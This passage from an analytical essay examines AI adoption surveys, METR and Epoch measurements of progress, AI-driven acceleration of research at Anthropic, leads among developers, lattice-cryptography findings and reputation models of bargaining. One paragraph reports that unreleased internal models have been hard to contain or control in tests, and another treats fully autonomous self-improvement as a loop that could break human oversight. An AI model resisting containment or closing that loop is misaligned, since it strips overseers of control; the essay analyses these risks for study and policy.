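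Only some of the reasons electrification took 40 years apply to AI. Electrification had to wait for power stations and wiring, whereas AI reaches most offices through computers they already own. Firms still have to redesign their work, but those with nothing to redesign can move faster. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports from payment records that 10 percent of small firms in the 2025 cohort had paid for an AI service within six months, a share that an older cohort took more than six years to reach. Part of that gap is due to there being much less AI to buy six years ago. Still, if young firms built around AI displace older ones, an economy can reorganise sooner than its existing organisations do.

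### Access, use and hours

"Adoption" can mean several things. A law firm that buys AI licences for all its lawyers has given them access. Some of the lawyers then use the system for some number of hours a week. The firm's output may or may not rise. The firm may later delegate authority, for example by letting the system send contracts that no lawyer has read. Most surveys measure use, which is easier to count than output or authority.

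The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the largest regular survey of American businesses. It draws on a sample of 1.2 million businesses, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The Bureau sends it to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. The AI question covers the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

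In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18 percent. That jump reflects the new wording, so only figures from after the change are comparable. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the national rate at 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows the rate staying between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, so most of the rise came after that. If businesses kept adopting AI at the average pace from November to October, half would be using it in about three years.

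Later figures may be harder to interpret. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to mean AI.

Most businesses are small, and the national rate gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison calculates that an average of 40.7 percent used AI over the six surveys to early October, up from around 30 percent in February. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms were using AI around the turn of the year, and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. This doesn't mean that 32 percent of workers used AI, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses it.

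Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed households instead of businesses. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they report that nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, and that 23 percent of employed people had used it for work in the previous week. Overall adoption had been faster than that of the personal computer or the internet after their first mass-market products. Yet they estimated that generative AI assisted with only 1 to 5 percent of all working hours. The same survey can therefore be evidence of rapid or slow diffusion, depending on whether one counts people or hours.

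Executives show a similar pattern. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The 69 percent is far above the Census figure, but the two surveys cover different countries and kinds of firm, and "actively use" is a looser test than use in the last two weeks.

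### Output and authority

The best evidence on what workers gain from AI comes from Denmark, where researchers can match survey answers to official records of pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched these records to surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, conducted in late 2023 and 2024 in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Chatbot use was widespread, and many employers encouraged it. Users saved about 3 percent of their time on average. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

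These results are precise but old, because they describe people consulting chatbots before many firms had agents that could carry out a long task alone. Pay and hours are also imperfect measures of output, since a worker might produce more for the same salary.

More recent surveys still find small effects. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years, far less than Christiano's four-year doubling of world output would require. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected employment, 95.7 percent of those that answered reported no change, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and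 decreases. Managers would probably have noticed a transformation, though they may be bad at noticing gradual effects.

Anthropic's Economic Index looks at tasks instead of firms, using conversations with Claude models on Anthropic's consumer site and through the interface that mostly serves businesses (Anthropic, 2026). The first edition found that 57 percent of use was augmentation, in which the person works with the system, and 43 percent was automation, in which the system performs the task directly, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). A later study measured the share of an occupation's tasks that show up in actual use, which was 74.5 percent for computer programmers and 70.1 percent for customer service representatives, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. These data are good evidence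 of what people try to do with Claude, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all programming Claude does, because they don't cover work done without Claude.

These sources provide little information about delegated authority, which matters most for control. The Index counts having Claude translate a paragraph as automation, even though the user gives up no decision. Conversely, a chief executive might approve everything an AI adviser recommends, and a survey would record only that the company uses AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems to which chief executives could defer on most of their big decisions, and questions whether "normal" is the right word for such a technology.

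Narayanan answers that people should prevent this. In the keynote he says that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government even if the systems had good values, and that avoiding it will take policy and politics. Human control is therefore partly a recommendation, and he and Kapoor openly describe their thesis as a prescription as well as a prediction. But slow adoption so far can't show that organisations will keep their authority once AI advice is usually better than their own judgement. Competition may push them to give it up one decision at a time, without any confrontation.

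### Prices and the fastest adopters

Some measures show much faster uptake. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, twice the share that told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The series appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers may not be representative of American businesses. Payment also shows only access, and many firms pay for software that hardly anybody uses. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, cites OpenAI figures showing that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users used its reasoning models on a given day in 2025.

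Falling prices encourage adoption, but only up to a point. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and AI would save $3 of a clerk's time on each. Redesigning the process, testing it and retraining the staff would cost $1 million. If the AI costs $2 a claim, the insurer gains $100,000 a year and needs ten years to recover its investment, so it will probably wait. If the price falls to 20 cents, the insurer gains $280,000 a year and recovers the investment in just over three and a half years. Even if the AI becomes free, payback still takes about three years and four months. Further adoption then depends on making the redesign cheaper. Better AI might also do that by planning or testing the new process.

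Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anybody. They can install a coding agent in minutes and run the code to see whether it works, so software is a good place to look for rapid effects. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI cut the coding time to zero and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go one and a half times as fast. He says many companies now have AI write nearly all their code and ship software moderately faster than before.

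### AI companies as their own customers

The most serious difficulty for the diffusion argument is that an AI company can speed up its own research without waiting for anyone else. It builds both the model and the tools around it, and can give them to its own researchers the same day, without consent from patients or approval from regulators. These researchers know the technology better than any other workforce, and their employer has strong reasons to reorganise around it.

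AI companies are already adopting AI quickly in their own research. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows that OpenAI's median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, with most of the increase after July. Factory owners took decades to make a comparable change. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, a research organisation, estimates that Anthropic recently made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

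Spending on agents measures use, and much of it could be wasted. But the objection could hold even if the whole economy doesn't benefit. If research speeds up enough inside one company, it might gain a large lead while hospitals and insurers are still running pilot projects. Some uses of that lead would need very little diffusion. A government that wants to break into a rival's computers needs only a few hundred specialists to adopt the technology.

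Narayanan and Kapoor have softened their position on self-improving AI somewhat. In their 2025 guide, they said their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still thinks that self-improvement alone would not put everybody out of work, since it would not shorten a clinical trial or rewrite a regulation. That reply works well for medicine and employment, but less well for military power or for research that consists mostly of computation.

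Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on gathering evidence in their November restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of social transformation. They say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress towards it regularly. They suspect that AI is improving much faster on tasks with an automatic check, such as making a program run faster, than on open-ended ones.

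### Tests of open-ended research

Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on the research questions of two papers by human researchers. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credit for computing and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

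Both papers were rejected, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had started from, but discarded them after small tests on weak data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the experiment. Both also exceeded the conference's nine-page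 limit.

These findings call for caution because the test covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on approaches of their own. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate and that this could influence their work. The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but it had not yet tested Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Fable 5. A result about particular models in the summer of 2026 can also go out of date within months.

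PostTrainBench tests whether an AI system can train a small language model to perform better, which is a real part of AI research with an automatic score. The best result rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 23.2 percent by March 2026 and 44.7 percent by August, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). That fits the view that checkable tasks improve fastest. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic had a language model sort coding problems by difficulty. Claude Code's success on open-ended problems, where neither the solution nor the criteria for success were clear, rose from under 20 percent in September 2025 to 76 percent in May 2026. That rise fits the view less well, though an open-ended coding problem is still much smaller than a research paper, and Anthropic was measuring its own product.

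If the judgment problem persists, how much it slows AI research will depend heavily on the share of the work that AI can't speed up. Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up on half of the work makes research about twice as fast. On 80 percent of the work, it makes research nearly 5 times as fast, and on 99 percent, about 50 times. Nobody knows how large the remaining share is, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Even a fivefold speed-up, which falls well short of an explosion, would fit five years of progress into one. Hospitals might barely notice in that time, but rival developers and governments would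 have much less time to negotiate.

### Closing the loop

In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures, Narayanan sets these research failures aside because he thinks developers might overcome them in the near future. He argues instead from the difference between automating tasks and automating a whole process. He takes the top level of Anthropic's automation scale, which still stood at zero, to mean full autonomy on single tasks. Even if every task reached that level, he expects people to keep doing the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. This would slow research down, which he welcomes because it gives people enough points at which to oversee the process.

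He makes an exception for what he calls "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI systems do all the work of developing their successors. He writes that the balance between human and AI agency can break in such a loop. He considers the loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses, and he quotes OpenAI as agreeing that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), developers had not reached full RSI by August 2026, when people still selected the research goals.

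The exception matters for bargaining because most of the leverage in the diffusion argument belongs to people who can refuse a product. A hospital can decline to buy a diagnostic system, and a medical regulator can decline to license it, but neither has any say over a system that a company uses only for its own research. A handful of companies, and whichever governments could stop them, would decide whether to close the loop. If they believe that whoever closes it first will stay ahead for good, they face something close to a decisive encounter, and each has a reason to commit itself before the others do. If they expect limited computing power and slow experiments to hold research back anyway, they lose less by waiting and have time to agree on rules and revise them.

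## Measurements of AI progress and of the leaders' lead

### How often technologies jump

How much a company would gain by closing the loop first depends on how abruptly AI then improves and how far ahead the company already is. Researchers can measure both to some extent, and the history of other technologies is a reasonable place to start for estimating abruptness.

The research group AI Impacts (2015) looked for cases in which a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its past trend, and updated its survey until 2021. Kokotajlo was one of the four main authors. For each measure, such as the longest bridge span, the group extended the past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many more years the trend would have taken to reach the new record. For example, if a speed record has been rising by 2 miles an hour each year and a new machine beats the predicted speed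 by 30 miles an hour, the jump equals 15 years of progress at the earlier rate.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend, five clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and another 48 possible jumps where the earlier record was too patchy to be sure. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the clear jumps of more than a century. That overstates how common such jumps are in general, because the survey mostly covers trends that somebody already suspected of jumping. The two AI trends in the survey were fairly smooth. Chess program ratings were never ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition system, wasn't that far ahead of its trend either.

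Some of the largest jumps gave nobody much power. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Grace found that single features of a product, such as its height or size, jumped much more often than measures of overall performance. That fits Christiano's argument that usefulness rises more steadily than individual abilities.

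Nuclear weapons are a much more worrying case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. In 1945 they reached about 4,500 times its strength, a gain that would have taken some 7,000 years at the old rate. Grace suggests several possible reasons. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, and by the time anybody understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort. The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb with slightly too little produces no nuclear explosion. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so somebody who tracked only the cost of explosives might have missed a major military change.

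A jump can also come from smooth progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Ballistic missiles have a similar threshold, because they coast for most of their flight and so have to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. The first intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

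### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent tries every task six times. METR then fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

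An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on a third and gave mixed results on the rest. An employer could delegate a good deal to the model if they knew which tasks were which, but would otherwise have to check everything.

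On its current set of 228 tasks, METR estimates a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, which means yearly growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times, respectively. The last figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the older set of 170, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which implies tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the update, also estimates about tenfold growth a year. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can't expand as quickly.

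METR has almost run out of tasks hard enough to test the prediction. Only 31 of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and it had to estimate the human time for 26 of those. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even Opus 4.5's horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from under three hours to over twelve. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days from there, the best models would have passed 16 hours in April 2026. Since May, time horizons have been of little use for telling how far apart the strongest agents are.

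The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR likens the human times to those of a new employee who doesn't know the project, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do everything an experienced engineer does in a day.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

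The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average would be misleading, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and the old ones become too easy. Epoch instead estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. It uses this kind of formula for a related index of mathematical ability, where the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

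1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* equal to 1, a model whose ability matches the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88 percent chance. Even if two models were never given the same test, Epoch can then compare them through other models that were given both tests. The units of the index are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

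In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models that don't reason in this way. The score also jumped at the start, when o1-mini scored 136.6 against 130.0 for the best earlier model, which put it about ten months ahead of the slower trend. AI Impacts wouldn't have recorded such a small jump. For questions of control, though, how long rivals needed to catch up matters more. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, passed o1-mini's score in a little over four months with a model that anybody could download.

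Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the faster trend is real. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checks how well each curve predicts later results. For three measures, including time horizons and the Epoch index, the best fit was two straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. It is therefore unclear whether AI progress moved up to a faster pace once or is still speeding up, and the two possibilities would leave very different amounts of time for negotiation.

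The fourth measure, from a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. This agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan's suspicion that AI is improving fastest on checkable tasks.

The historical survey provides little guidance on the chance of a larger jump in the Epoch index. Grace calculated that there were about 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, and that about 1.4 percent of new data points were such jumps. Thirteen models set new records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. The chance of at least one large jump in that period was about 0.2 percent based on the yearly rate, but about 17 percent if each record is treated as a new data point. Nobody knows which rate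 applies to a fast-moving field.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal benchmark scores, computing budgets, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

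Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, which includes models it hasn't released. METR found that scores on this version had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

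When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Epoch's published scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best released model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. The best model from any developer gained about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and about 18 a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.4 times as fast. These ratios are sensitive to the end date. The June record still stood in early August, and ending the calculation then lowers them to about 1.4 and 1.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that somebody looking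 only at public models could see a single step up in early 2026 and otherwise no change in pace, but that the scores of the unreleased models rule this out.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that's right, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that other factors had played a part in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data. AI systems couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

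Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions.

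Outside access is still useful, as a dispute over rounding shows. In August Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version to work out that one leading indicator stood at 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of 2 as a dramatic acceleration if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For governments or rivals to bargain over a limit of this kind, someone will have to measure the acceleration more precisely than anyone can now.

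### Whether the acceleration will compound

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and find better algorithms. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so the extra progress has to come from algorithms. To double the total, algorithms must now advance three times as fast if they used to supply half of the progress, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty.

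Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and their contributions multiply, so output grows with the square root of each. To get two to three times the output from the same computing power, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at a speed-up of about ten times, and notes that Anthropic employees informally report about twelve. If better models speed up researchers further and the effect keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

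The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. For algorithms to advance two and a half times as fast, the researchers need to be only 3.7 times as fast if labour has a weight of 70 percent, but 21 times as fast if its weight is 30 percent. A low weight also makes further acceleration harder, because computing power for experiments is then the main constraint and faster thinking doesn't relieve it.

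The futurist Ramez Naam had argued for the opposite conclusion six weeks earlier in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026). He expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version of such a loop, each improvement in AI leads to another a fifth as large, so the gains add up to only 1.25 times the first one and then stop. If each improvement led to another of equal size, progress would continue without outside help, and if each led to a larger one, progress would accelerate. Naam thinks that returns to research diminish sharply and that developers already need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace.

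Naam also thought the data showed no sign of acceleration. METR's study is evidence against that, but it is weaker evidence against his estimate of the loop, because a company that had moved from one steady pace to another twice as fast would produce the same scores over one year as a company in the early stages of an explosion. Cotra accepts diminishing returns too, so their disagreement is about whether each round of gains speeds up research by more than the next round's added difficulty slows it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from earlier data that it could. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can't become infinitely fast within a finite time unless the time needed for each trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, which would require training runs and experiments far shorter than today's. A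 much milder speed-up could still leave governments too little time to negotiate.

### How far ahead the leaders are

A faster pace at Anthropic would give it a growing lead only if its rivals hadn't sped up as well. The table below uses Epoch's scores to compare the companies. It takes each company's highest-scoring model up to 2 August 2026 and shows how long before its release another developer had released a model that scored at least as high.

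| Company | Model | Score | Released in 2026 | Behind the frontier at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 9 June | in front |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 23 April | in front |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 16 July | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 2 August | 5 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 19 February | 2 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 31 July | 8 months |
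| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 9 July | 7 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8 July | 7 months |

The margin of error on a leading model is about three points either way, or two to three months of progress, so the index can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead. The other lags are also rough, and Kimi K3's could be anywhere from about three to seven months given its margin of error. Release schedules affect the figures too. Google held the record in November 2025, but the index lists only its smaller models after February, so by the summer Google looked further behind than it may have been.

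Moonshot, a Chinese company, also matters because it publishes the weights of its models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and alter it, and the developer can't withdraw it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, and that a month later it led all open-weight models on another index. If such models stay about half a year behind, an agreement among the leading companies to restrict a capability would keep it from outsiders for only about half a year, unless the agreement also covered the companies that publish their weights.

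All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Nobody outside the companies knows how many months ahead the internal models are. Two companies with similar public models may therefore have very different internal ones, and a company that holds back a model for safety reasons will look weaker than it is. Rivals who suspect this can only guess how strong the company is, and one that guesses too low could threaten a party much stronger than it appears.

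The visible leads can be compared with Kokotajlo's 30-year military lead. For Kimi K3's lag of 133 days to equal 30 years of industrial-era progress, change would have to be about 82 times as fast as it was then, near the top of his range of 10 to 100. The 47 days between the releases of GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 would require change about 233 times as fast, well outside that range. But if one company alone kept up 1.9 times the pace of its rivals for a year, it would extend its lead by nearly eleven months, measured at its rivals' pace, and change would need to be only about 33 times as fast. The lower estimate for all developers is some evidence that others have sped up too, though not necessarily by as much.

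### Thresholds that a smooth index can hide

A developer's score can climb steadily while what it can do to others changes suddenly. For example, suppose that breaking a cipher takes 10^36 steps and an attacker can perform 10^24. If better mathematics cuts the number of steps needed by a factor of ten every month, the attacker will be unable to read any messages until the twelfth month, when it will be able to read any message it chooses.

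Governments are replacing much of today's encryption because a large quantum computer could break it. The main replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model and proofs checked by a computer. Three of them support the security of some lattice systems (The Record, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than designers would want. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical exponential algorithm takes 2^1000 steps, or about 10^301, while a typical quasi-polynomial one takes about 10^30.

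The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack doesn't break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group's panel of cryptographers expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue switching to the new systems. NIST, the agency that sets the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Separately, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that unpublished discoveries about the older cryptography now in use had led American officials to urge a faster switch that week, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

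According to the official account, nobody has crossed the threshold for the new standards. But nobody could have used the Epoch index or time horizons to predict when a model would find this algorithm, or whether the next one will be strong enough to break a standard. The intercontinental missile was predictable because engineers knew what speed it needed, whereas nobody knows which mathematical idea would break a given cipher or how capable a model must be to find it.

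Slow diffusion makes this kind of threshold more dangerous. An attacker can use a new method as soon as it has the necessary computers, while banks, hospitals and ministries may need years to replace their encryption.

Such an advantage would still be awkward to use for an aggressive commitment. As in the game of Chicken, the other side has to know about the commitment, so a government that threatened its rivals with a secret codebreaking method would have to reveal that it had one. The rivals could then move their most important messages to other systems. The government might do better to keep the method secret and continue reading their messages, which would also give it an unusually good idea of what they would accept in the next negotiation.

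## Models of repeated dealing: when reputation restrains a hard bargainer

### The restraint condition

Most parties that hold back in a negotiation do so because they will have to negotiate again, not to protect a source of information as a codebreaker does.

Suppose a company supplies AI systems to hospitals, and could threaten to switch off one hospital's system unless the hospital pays extra. The threat would gain the company an amount *g* now. Later customers would hear about it and insist on safeguards or lower prices, which would cost the company *L* in each of its next *N* deals. A loss in the next deal counts *d* times as much as the same loss today, where *d* is a number below 1 that allows for impatience and for the chance that there is no next deal. The later losses add up to

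*L* × (*d* + *d*^2 + … + *d*^*N*) = *L* × *d*(1 − *d*^*N*)/(1 − *d*)

The company does better by holding back if *g* is smaller than this total. If *L* is $1 million and *d* is 0.95, a hundred later deals deter threats worth up to about $18.9 million, and ten deter threats worth up to about $7.6 million. The table shows the value of the largest threat that later deals can deter, as a multiple of *L*.

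| Later dealings | *d* = 0.90 | *d* = 0.95 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 18.9 | 62.8 |
| Endless | 9 | 19 | 99 |

Extra dealings eventually add very little deterrence, because the company hardly cares about distant ones. With *d* at 0.95, even an endless series can't deter the company from pursuing a gain of more than 19 times *L*. In a decisive encounter, *g* is above this limit, so reputation doesn't restrain anybody.

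Expecting a decisive showdown also weakens restraint in the bargains before it. If the company thinks the showdown will follow its tenth deal, it stops counting the other ninety, and the limit immediately falls from 18.9 to 7.6. The limit also falls if the company doesn't know when the showdown will come. If there is a 5 percent chance before each deal that a showdown ends the series, *d* effectively falls from 0.95 to about 0.90, and the limit for an endless series falls from 19 to about 9.3. Restraint weakens less when conduct in the small bargains affects the showdown, for instance by determining who has allies.

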